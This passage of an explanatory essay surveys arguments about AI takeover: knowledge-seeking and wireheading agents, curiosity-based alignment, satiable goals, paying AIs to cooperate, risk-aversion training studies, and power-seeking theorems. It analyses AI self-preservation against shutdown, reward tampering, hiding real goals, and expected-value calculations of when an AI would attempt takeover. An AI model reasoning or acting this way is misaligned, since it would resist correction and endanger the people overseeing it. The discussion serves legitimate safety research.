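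Orseau removed the flaw with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), where "stochastic" means involving chance. Their new agent values information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces its uncertainty about which world it is in. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write this as

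IG(e) = Ent(w before e) − Ent(w after e)

where e is the new observation and w is the set of probabilities the agent gives to its hypotheses. Ent is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, it is −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ, and the answer is in bits.

The mining AI's beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits. After the 80% survey, its entropy would be 0.59 bits if the survey pointed north and 0.85 if it pointed south, for an average of 0.70. The expected information gain is about 0.27 bits. The 55% survey, which was worthless to the mining AI, has an expected gain of about 0.007 bits. An agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake would take that survey too, if it had no more informative option. But it would gain nothing from tossing a coin it knew to be fair, because the result would not change its beliefs about the world.

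An agent's uncertainty limits how much it can learn. With n equally likely hypotheses, it can gain at most log₂ n bits, so an agent curious only about the two mining sites would soon run out of things to learn. An agent curious about the whole universe would have far more to learn, much of it in places where nobody has looked, and it might want telescopes, particle accelerators and probes to get that information.

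Some answers also raise new questions. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) defines a question's "generativity" as the number of new gaps in knowledge that answering it opens, relative to what the agent already knows. If an AI's goal were to close every gap it was aware of, answering a highly generative question could leave it with more gaps to close than before.

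The agent's behaviour also depends on how far ahead it looks. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines knowledge-seeking agents that maximise what they learn up to a fixed time step m. If m were a week away, the agent would have little use for a probe that took a thousand years to report back. An agent with a very distant m might spend centuries building instruments before learning much from them.

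Tomasik argues that almost any goal would lead an AI to colonise space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. He finds it implausible that sufficiently advanced intelligences would stay on Earth, unless colonisation proved impossible or someone had ruled it out in a way that survived the AI's changes to itself. He treats learning as useful for other goals, so an AI that wanted knowledge for its own sake would have an even more direct reason to go.

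An AI that wanted only information would start out on Earth, where the nearest metal and power stations would be the quickest to use. It could leave the Earth to people and explore the rest of the universe, since the Earth makes up only about 0.2% of the mass of the planets in the solar system. But that would slow it down, and it would have no reason to accept even a small delay for people's sake.

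Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showed that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. This might stop it from wrecking something just to see what would happen. But the traps it avoids are those that would cut off its own learning, so destroying a city would not count as one if the agent could keep learning elsewhere.

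### Certain inputs or internal states

Carla, the biologist who only wants to see "found" on her screen, could tamper with the instrument instead of making the trip. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of AI would tamper with their own observations in a similar way. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its surroundings. The agent can program the box to change what it observes without changing the surroundings themselves.

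They compared four agents based on AIXI, which differ in what they value and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | a high reward signal | sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | observations that count as reaching its goal | produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | feeds itself a predictable sequence |
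| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | avoids relying on it |

The reinforcement-learning agent's decision depends on P, the probability it assigns to the box existing. Let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Ring and Orseau show that the agent will use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). A more rewarding outside world raises this threshold, from about 67% when r is 0.5 to about 91% when r is 0.9, which delays the self-deception but doesn't prevent it.

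The box is no use to the knowledge-seeking agent because it can show the agent only what the agent told it to show. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked in this way. Ring and Orseau's case is partly informal, and they call their support for most of their claims "arguments" rather than proofs. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns an ideal version that already knows how its world works, but they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn this.

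An AI absorbed in its own inputs might need only a small computer, a supply of electricity and a guarantee that nobody would interfere, but the guarantee would be hard to get. The same is true of an AI that wanted to spend its existence in a pleasant dream. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite agents' programs, the reinforcement-learning agent came to behave, under simple conditions, exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It could get the maximum reward for as long as its program stayed intact, so all it had left to do was protect that program.

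The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. People able to switch it off are an obvious threat, so an otherwise withdrawn AI might become dangerous if it were far more capable than they are. Tomasik thinks a simple AI that only stimulates its own reward might stay where it is, but a sufficiently advanced one might colonise space to defend itself against aliens. It might also want to learn whether it could change physics to fit in more reward before the stars die out.

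The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice. It can't see danger coming if it fills its senses with a predictable sequence, but it makes prediction errors if it looks outside. Ring and Orseau think it may well prefer the predictable sequence, in which case it might be easy to defeat.

One way to stop an AI from "wireheading", or stimulating its own reward directly, is to define its utility over its model of the outside world instead of over its inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this as the natural solution. An AI built this way would not fake a paperclip counter, because its model would show that no paperclips had appeared. This makes the AI more useful to its owner, but it also restores the paperclip AI's reason to want real metal.

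Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad human-like abilities. Their test was whether an agent does what its design specifies. The knowledge-seeking agent passes because it seeks information about every part of its surroundings, but this could also bring it into conflict with people.

### An undisturbed world

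An AI that wanted to see how the world would go without it would have a much stronger reason to leave people alone. Digging mines or frightening people would spoil what it wanted to observe. In the earlier inequality, p − k > c, k is large for such an AI because taking over would damage its goal. A large lead would not prevent that damage, since even an effortless takeover changes the course of events.

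Watching people could also take little energy. Recording ten million bits a second for each of eight billion people would mean writing 8 × 10¹⁶ bits a second. If the AI kept reusing the same storage, erasing the old bits would take about 0.0002 watts at Landauer's limit. Equipment a billion times less efficient would still need only about 230 kilowatts for this step. Cameras and permanent storage would add to the total, but none of this would require the energy output of a star.

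What counts as a disturbance is hard to define. If the AI objected only to its own influence, it would not stop another AI from taking over. If it objected to the influence of any AI, it would have a reason to stop people from building more AIs, and might take permanent control of the chip factories, like the easily satisfied AI that wanted security.

The AI would also have to stay hidden, because people behave differently when they know somebody is watching. It could not cure diseases or answer questions without disturbing what it was studying, so a company would have little commercial reason to build one.

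### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

When Elon Musk introduced his AI company xAI in July 2023, he suggested that curiosity could make AI safe. He said a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a universe with humans is more interesting than one without them. He remarked that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which would require somebody to decide whose morality to use. xAI has described its mission as speeding up human scientific discovery and advancing our shared understanding of the universe. That mission doesn't depend on Musk's argument, because human scientists could use an AI to pursue it even if the AI weren't curious itself.

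Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the idea of a curious AI but thought the plan would fail, and that the outcome would be worse if it succeeded. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Or it might study happy people until it had learned what it wanted, then move on. Scientists who had built colonies of contented rats did this when they went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

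Musk compared a planet full of people with a barren one, but a maximally curious AI could compare the Earth as it is with everything else it could do with the same matter. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection to xAI's plan. It argues that even an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because free and healthy people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

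Much therefore depends on what the AI wants to know about people. For many questions, a sample would be enough. About 9,600 people chosen at random would let it estimate what share of humanity has some trait to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, and studying the other eight billion would add little. For questions about the past, a good enough record might replace the people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals as an inconvenience and run simulations from the scans.

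Tomasik's discussion of simulation partly supports Musk's side. He doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate the planet's exact physics, because a precise simulation seems to need more matter and energy than the process it imitates. If the AI wanted to know in full detail what the people now alive would do next, the most efficient way to find out might be to let them act and observe the result. But Tomasik also expects a superintelligence to use coarser models where they were good enough and to build laboratories where they weren't. An AI interested in the general principles of human society might never need the detail that only real people can provide.

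Another defense of the plan is that people will continue to produce surprises, so a patient AI would keep them alive. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* includes a term for the value of leaving a question open, and an AI that killed its subjects would lose the chance to ask better questions later. This is a good reason not to destroy people before studying them properly, but it weakens as the AI learns more, and a small captive population might preserve most of that value.

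Some designs would lose interest in a subject sooner than others. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) takes up an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an agent looks for the observations that would most improve its predictions, given its present abilities. Such an agent would leave a subject once it stopped making progress, so it could stop studying people either because it had mastered the subject or because it was stuck.

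Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the kind of curiosity they intend. Developers might reward behaviour that looks curious and end up with an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could then empty the solar system so that there were no positions left to be unsure of. Or they might get an AI that judges how interesting something is by its complexity, and replaces people with random noise because noise is more complex.

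Orseau and his colleagues' definition avoids the noise problem, since random noise brings no information gain once the agent knows it is random. It also helps with the emptied solar system. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent that only wanted to predict everything correctly might jump into a trap where every observation was the same, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in doing so. A precise definition can therefore rule out some of Alexander's disasters, if developers can get an AI to adopt it. It doesn't rule out his fruit fly example, because scientists have something real to learn from studying fruit flies.

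Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible, and to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI whose final goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey the order to stop.

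## Which goals could be met with a small share of resources?

People who doubt the takeover argument point to several kinds of goals that may give an AI little to gain from a large share of resources. For some goals, each extra resource helps less than the one before. An AI that wants to keep a garden tidy may gain very little from owning a planet, while one that wants to know everything can always use another telescope. Other goals end at a date, concern one place, are met by any result that is good enough, or consist of rules about the AI's own conduct.

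### A satiable goal in numbers

Let r be the share of all reachable resources that an AI controls, from 0 to 1, and let its utility be

u(r) = r/(r + k)

The constant k is the share of resources at which the AI is half satisfied. Suppose that k is 10⁻⁸ and that people let the AI have a millionth of all resources as long as it cooperates. Its utility is then 10⁻⁶/(10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸), or about 0.99, and owning everything would raise that to almost 1. If a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, then under the rule p > c (attempt a takeover when the chance of success exceeds the value of cooperating), it should cooperate unless its chance of success is above about 0.99. Under the same rule, an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above one in a million.

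| Share under cooperation | Chance the satiable AI needs | Chance the proportional AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the AI could reach a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, a millionth of everything would be 100,000 stars. Nobody can hand those over today, so people would have to promise them. If the AI thought the promise had a 50% chance of being kept, it would attempt a takeover even if its chance of success were just under 50%. Offering it a one-gigawatt data centre instead would leave it almost entirely unsatisfied, because the data centre uses less than a hundred-quadrillionth of the Sun's output.

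A satiable goal therefore usually fails because k turns out too large. If engineers aimed for k = 10⁻⁸ and got 10⁻³, the AI's utility would still level off, but so late that a millionth of the resources would be worth only about 0.001 to it. It would then attempt a takeover even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

### Deadlines, places and rules

A cleaning AI that wants an office to be spotless until midnight on Friday has no use for a space probe and may not have time to seize a power station. But a very fast AI could do a lot by Friday, and because nothing after the deadline matters to it, it might dump its solvents in the river. Its goal may also change. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) that short-sighted preferences could be unstable while an AI is in use and give way to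 longer-term ones.

For a goal about one place, *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, a contribution to an online discussion of Mallen's proposal, suggests making an AI want a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk. Its utility would be

∫ e^(−0.231t) × [1 if the cube is on the desk at time t, otherwise 0] dt

with t in years, from now onwards. The weight halves every three years, so the first three years supply half of all the utility there is to have, and everything after year 30 supplies about a thousandth. Developers could satisfy this wish without interfering with the AI's training or its work. The trouble starts if the AI expects somebody to move the cube. It would then have a reason to control whoever has a key to the office, and Bostrom's AI that cares only about its home planet shows how much distant matter the defence of one place could use.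 The discounting helps here, because a scheme that took a century to pay off would be worth almost nothing.

Rules about the agent's own conduct are different because they don't require any particular state of the world. An AI doesn't need extra resources to refuse to lie. Apart from the loopholes that Carlsmith describes, the danger is that such a rule turns into a goal about the world. An AI that wants to minimize the total number of lies could tell one to prevent a thousand, and it could prevent a great many by controlling every newspaper and telephone network.

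In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill describe an AI that cares only about human welfare and is extremely averse to the worst outcomes. It might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of something even worse. They advise developers against combining that much caution with a goal of maximising welfare, and think caution fits better with following instructions within fixed limits. An AI that aims to follow instructions would see seriously breaking the rules as the catastrophe to avoid, and the obvious way to avoid it is to obey them.

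### "Good enough", and a million paperclips

A satisficer accepts any result that meets its standard. For example, it might take the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Renting a factory would meet that standard, but seizing every factory might too, and the standard gives the satisficer no reason to prefer renting.

One proposed fix is a "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from the best few per cent of the plans an ordinary person might suggest. If one in a million of all the plans the person might suggest were disastrous, and the agent picked from the top 1%, its chance of picking a disastrous one would be at most one in ten thousand. According to a reply in the discussion on Forethought's newsletter, how to train such an agent is still an open problem.

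In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that even a goal with an exact end could lead an AI to capture resources. He imagines an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it could still use the rest of the planet to keep checking.

Suppose an AI has recounted its paperclips several times, and its remaining doubt about the total is one in a trillion. Taking over the world could raise its expected utility by no more than that. If people would melt down the paperclips after a failed attempt, the AI would need a chance of failure below one in a trillion for the attempt to be worthwhile. Even a slight aversion to fighting would probably be enough to stop it.

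But people might leave the paperclips intact after a failed takeover. The AI would then have almost nothing to lose by trying, because switching it off would not destroy them. It could accept very poor odds of success to raise its certainty by a trillionth. Bostrom's story depends on an agent that puts a tiny gain in certainty above every drawback and risk of getting it, and an AI that has finished its only task and cares about nothing else comes close to this.

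A small penalty for the AI's own effort would give it a reason to stop checking. It would stop if another hour of checking lowered its utility by a billionth and could raise it by at most a trillionth. The penalty would have to be limited to the electricity that the AI itself used, because an AI that disliked all use of electricity would have a reason to shut down the grid.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

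Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in AIs that might defeat humanity but could not count on it than in very powerful ones. An attack by such an AI is less likely to succeed, which also gives the AI less motive to try. Under the rule above, it cooperates as long as p is below c. If nobody can make AIs that are reliably safe, Shulman suggested building ones whose demands take few resources to meet. People could also make credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

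Thornley and MacAskill quantify this idea, starting with an AI that wants paperclips, values resources in proportion to their amount, and has a 50% chance of taking over. It would prefer a deal to rebellion only if people offered it more than half the universe, and it might reasonably doubt that they would keep their promise.

They would rather train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. They think this attitude is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. Their recommended utility function for an AI with wealth w, in dollars, is

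u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

It never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of winning everything by rebelling, and thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. An offer of x dollars is enough if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x reaches about $394. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90% sure of being paid, $82 in total would do. This utility function also makes the AI's choices between gambles independent of how much it already owns, so it wouldn't become bolder as its savings grew.

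An AI that is too averse to risk might steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. A much less risk-averse AI might still be affordable. If the 0.01 in the formula were ten thousand times smaller, the offer would rise to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for a superintelligence's labour.

The formula also shows when this approach fails. If the AI gave rebellion a 52% chance and payment a 51% chance, no offer would be large enough, because even infinite wealth is worth only 1. Forethought accepts that an AI almost certain of victory would rebel. The hope is to make deals first with weaker AIs, or with the same AI earlier in training, when it might suspect that any opportunity to escape was a test. People could pay those AIs to reveal their real goals or to help make later AIs safe. That help would have to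 come in time, and an AI that expected to become much stronger could accept payment now and rebel later.

Trust is another difficulty, because developers control nearly everything an AI sees and often test it with fictional offers. Thornley and MacAskill review proposals from various authors between 2023 and 2026, including personal promises, company teams that pay AIs, charitable trusts and legal rights to own property. They expect a long record of small payments to earn more trust than a large promise would. The same calculation applies to a rival's bribe. If the AI thought the rival's offer had a 50% chance of being honoured and its employer's had a 51% chance, it would choose $394 from its employer over the whole universe from the rival.

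Mallen expects some AIs to end up with unintended wishes that take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish for high scores from the software that grades their work. He thinks developers should usually grant these wishes, and his proposal doesn't require anyone to make AIs risk-averse. He compares the wishes to hunger, which may lead a person to steal but is compatible with being a good person as long as there is food.

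He suggests that developers experiment to find a payment that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of getting what it wants most among the things that require few resources. In theory, an AI that wants only such things would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying.

When Mallen tried a version of this on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, it mostly denied having wishes of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for doing its task well, and Mallen paid the money. Two conversations can't establish whether the model had no wishes to reveal or preferred not to reveal them. Mallen thinks the biggest obstacle at present is probably identifying which wishes an AI has that would take few resources to satisfy. He also concedes that an AI might work less hard once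 it has most of what it wants, though he thinks a little extra training might fix that.

### Can training make an AI averse to risk?

Developers can safely offer an AI small gambles in training, but they need to know how it would treat an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it on astronomically large stakes. It chose the safe "cooperate" option 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after learning from worked examples. Training on pairs of better and worse answers instead raised the rate to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity directly raised it to 39%.

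The caution carried over, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude, which is impressive for so small a model, but it is weak protection. An AI with a 70% chance of cooperating at each of ten independent opportunities would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating at all ten. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote statements describing a cautious character, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and trained four models to behave as if these statements were always in front of them. The training used open-ended situations, without the menus of numbered gambles that appear in the main test. In one test question, the model imagines that it has $70,000 in the bank and can choose between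 two gambles. The cautious choice is an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and the other is a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. With either gamble, the model loses its $70,000 if it doesn't win.

The two Gemma models took on the character much more fully than the two Qwen models. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the question, for instance by placing the decision within a longer piece of work, the best character-trained Qwen models gave the desired answer 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the menus. On Gemma, the older methods did as well as character training or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious. In one test, it rejected every bet it should have accepted.

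All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate reward. That could be useful, because a wish for immediate reward is one of those Mallen would grant because they take few resources, but he also considers short-sighted goals unstable. The money in both experiments was imaginary, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The experiments show that training can change how a model answers questions about gambles, but they are much weaker evidence about what a capable AI would do with a real chance to take over.

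### When one goal among several has no limit

Mallen describes an AI whose motivation is 90% wishes that take few resources to satisfy and 10% ambition. Once developers have satisfied those wishes, the AI has almost nothing left to act on except its ambition. Rulers who feed a hostile population face a similar risk, since people who don't have to search for food have more time to organise a rebellion. The satisfied wishes still give the AI some reason to hold back, because it would lose what it has if somebody caught it pursuing its ambition.

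How much good they do depends on what "90%" means. Suppose the satiable AI from the table also values resources in proportion to their amount, and that its total utility is

0.9 × r/(r + 10⁻⁸) + 0.1 × r

The AI values a millionth of everything at about 0.89 and owning everything at 1, so it needs an 89% chance of success, instead of 99%, before it would attempt a takeover. The ambitious part of its goals makes it somewhat more dangerous, but people can still deter it.

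Now suppose the 90:10 split describes the satisfaction the AI gets from owning a millionth of all resources, with 0.9 coming from the satiable goal and 0.1 from the ambitious one. Owning everything would multiply the ambitious part by a million, to 100,000, while the satiable part would hardly change. This AI would attempt a takeover even if its chance of success were one in 100,000. If the ambitious goal supplied only a thousandth of the AI's satisfaction before a takeover, it would still supply about a thousand times as much as everything else afterward. The AI would then attempt a takeover with a one in a thousand chance of success.

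An unlimited goal that barely affects an AI's behavior when the stakes are small can therefore determine what it does when they are very large. This weakens any argument that an AI is safe because most of its goals are modest. Training an AI to be risk-averse avoids the problem only if the risk aversion applies to everything it wants. Forethought gives this as a reason to pay AIs in real resources instead of points. An AI could be cautious about points and still be willing to gamble for paperclips, but money can buy almost anything it might want.

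The AI's share also has to depend on good conduct. If the AI with the 89% threshold kept its millionth share for the satiable goal even after a failed takeover, that goal would no longer deter it, and it would attempt a takeover even with about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

### Would an AI that took over spare the Earth?

An AI might take control of the future and still leave the Earth to people, if sparing it cost little enough.

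The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, or roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is thousands of times what humanity uses. An AI could build a Dyson shell, a hypothetical shell of machinery around the Sun, with a gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth, and still collect nearly all the rest.

Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares the request to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which is about the same fraction as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would refuse. The comparison shows that being able to give something up easily is no reason to do so, but it leaves open whether an agent with some concern for others would give that much. The same fraction of a world economy of about $110 trillion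 is $50,000 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting gorillas, though they have also cleared a great deal of the forest that gorillas live in.

Perhaps people could trade for the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach Earth. They would have to offer the AI something worth more to it than whatever it could make with that energy itself. Economists can show that trade makes both sides better off than if they had left each other alone, but this doesn't show that the stronger side does better by trading than by taking.

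In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and all other sentient life. Like the paperclip AI, it would use up living things along with everything else, without making any special effort to kill them. An AI that has the whole Sun would lose very little by leaving a gap in its Dyson shell, but one that has only just taken over has little except the Earth. Yudkowsky says in the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless that such an AI could colonise the universe slightly earlier by using all the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface.

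The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks sparing people would take so few resources that an AI might do it even if it cared about them only slightly. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by closer to a month than a year. He thinks AIs could plausibly be at least a little kind to people, as people are to animals. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, while Soares and Yudkowsky think death is nearly certain.

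Let v be the largest share of its resources that an AI would give up to leave people alive and well. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources and v is a millionth, the AI is willing to give up a thousand times what is needed. If v is zero, the AI won't spare people if doing so takes any resources at all. Soares's argument concerns an AI whose v is zero, so Christiano can accept most of it and still expect many AIs to spare people.

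An AI with a satiable goal would lose even less utility by sharing. The AI with k = 10⁻⁸ would lose only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its utility by giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its resources. But it would also need some concern for people, however faint, to have any reason to give up even that much.

Yudkowsky agrees that a very tiny amount of caring would save us, but he argues that getting an AI to care a tiny bit is the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compares this to a computer that runs an old operating system most of the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of it, since somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11. His argument is strong if developers have to specify concern for people in full before an AI can have any, but weaker if an AI can pick up a faint or patchy version from human writing without anyone designing it.

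An AI with a slight interest in humanity might care about something other than people living the lives they want. Like a curious AI, it might settle for a small captive population or a good record of humanity. And if sparing the Earth would take almost none of an AI's resources, so would interfering with it, so an AI with a slight wish to improve people against their will could act on that too.

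## How large a part of the possible goals favours takeover?

Some AIs would be content with a millionth of all resources, while others would give up that share for a tiny chance of owning everything. The proportion of possible goals that lead to each attitude depends heavily on how one chooses to count goals.

Counting goals doesn't show what share of them favours takeover, because there are infinitely many of every kind. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires would make Sia prefer the first, and infinitely many others would make her prefer the second.

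A claim about what most goals would lead an AI to do requires some way to measure how large one group of goals is compared with another. The satiable AI described earlier is half satisfied by a share k of all resources, and almost fully satisfied by a millionth of them if k is below 10⁻⁸. Suppose we know only that k lies between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that k is below 10⁻⁸ is about one in 100 million. If k is equally likely to fall between any two consecutive powers of ten in that range, the chance is one in five. Both are reasonable ways to describe ignorance about k, and we can't choose between them just from knowing what a goal is.

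The word "favours" also needs a definition. The philosopher Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. The mathematical work below mostly avoids this question by assuming that an agent maximises expected utility, or a sum of rewards, and working out which act does that best.

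### Shuffling the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to compare groups of goals without first deciding how probable each goal is. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training an AI with rewards), in which the world is a finite set of states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how patient the agent is. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 times the same reward now. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most discounted reward.

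They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have.

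Suppose an AI can either shut down for good or go to a junction, from which it can move to any of nine other states and stay there. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5, the average of a single draw. The junction has a POWER of 0.9, the average of the best of nine draws.

These figures depend on how one draws the rewards. For example, if the AI were certain to want only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. So Turner and colleagues take any list of rewards, consider every way of shuffling it among the states, and count how many shuffles favour each option. Ten different rewards can be shuffled among the ten final states in 3,628,800 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 362,880 of them, or a tenth. A patient AI, which cares mainly about where it ends up, would therefore avoid shutdown in nine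 shuffles out of ten.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If a list of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the nine other states gives a list that makes carrying on the best choice. Different lists give different swapped lists, so shutdown can't be best in more lists than carrying on is. The general theorem applies whenever relabelling some states turns the options after one action into part of a larger set of options after another. Under some further conditions, the action with more options is then strictly better in at least as many shuffles of the rewards as the other action is. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular majority. The 90% figure comes from this example, in which each of the ten states is equally likely to be the favourite.

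A tie counts for neither side, which matters for AIs that are easy to satisfy. Suppose five of the ten final states give a reward of 1 and the other five give 0. The AI can always get a reward of 1 by carrying on, because at least four of the good states lie beyond the junction. But in half of the shuffles, shutdown also gives a reward of 1. A patient AI would then have no lasting reason to avoid shutdown, and even a slight reluctance to fight its operators could make it accept.

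The result also depends on how patient the AI is. At γ = 0, it would compare only the rewards of its two possible next states, shutdown and the junction. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so having nine more places to go makes no difference.

Turner and colleagues also apply their result to Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. A player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state that never changes, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other states. For most ways of shuffling rewards among these states, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid dying immediately, even though most of those rewards don't resemble the game's usual score.

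However, having more power is not always the best way to achieve a goal. In one small example environment, going north gives the agent a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east gives it 2/3, but north-east is the better first move for two-thirds of randomly drawn goals. Similarly, an airport offers more destinations than a village bus stop, but most villagers may only want to go to the next town.

The argument that an agent will probably avoid shutdown applies equally to any other permanent state. When several such states are available, an agent that maximises average reward will usually end up somewhere other than any given one. A robot will probably not stay switched off forever, but it will also probably not stay forever at one chosen spot on the floor, or rule the world forever in any one precisely described way.

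### How far the theorems reach

Turner and colleagues say their results do not prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas trained policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks involve hidden information. Designers also try to choose good rewards, so arbitrarily shuffled rewards may be a poor guide to the ones they choose. The definition of power can also mislead when an agent doesn't know its options. For example, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

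*The Veto Variable* describes two examples of later work that relaxes some of these assumptions. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers whose objectives can be changed, including some that do not choose optimally. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered the goals that would be compatible with an agent's training. Assuming that the agent had learned one of these goals, they argued mathematically that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This approach narrows the range of goals but still requires a way to compare those that remain.

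Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled resources directly in 2016. As Tarsney describes it, the agent in their model divides its resources among separate regions of its world. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how the resources spent at one step produce new ones at the next. This model is more relevant to resource capture than one about a shutdown button. But its results depend on particular rules for producing resources, so they give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

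### Does avoiding shutdown lead to takeover?

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as an argument for catastrophe. One is that the theorem does not explain why an AI would seek control in the first place. It does give a reason for an AI to avoid shutdown, which would help to explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already seeking control. Turner and colleagues go further and suggest that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they present this as a conjecture. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could use it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

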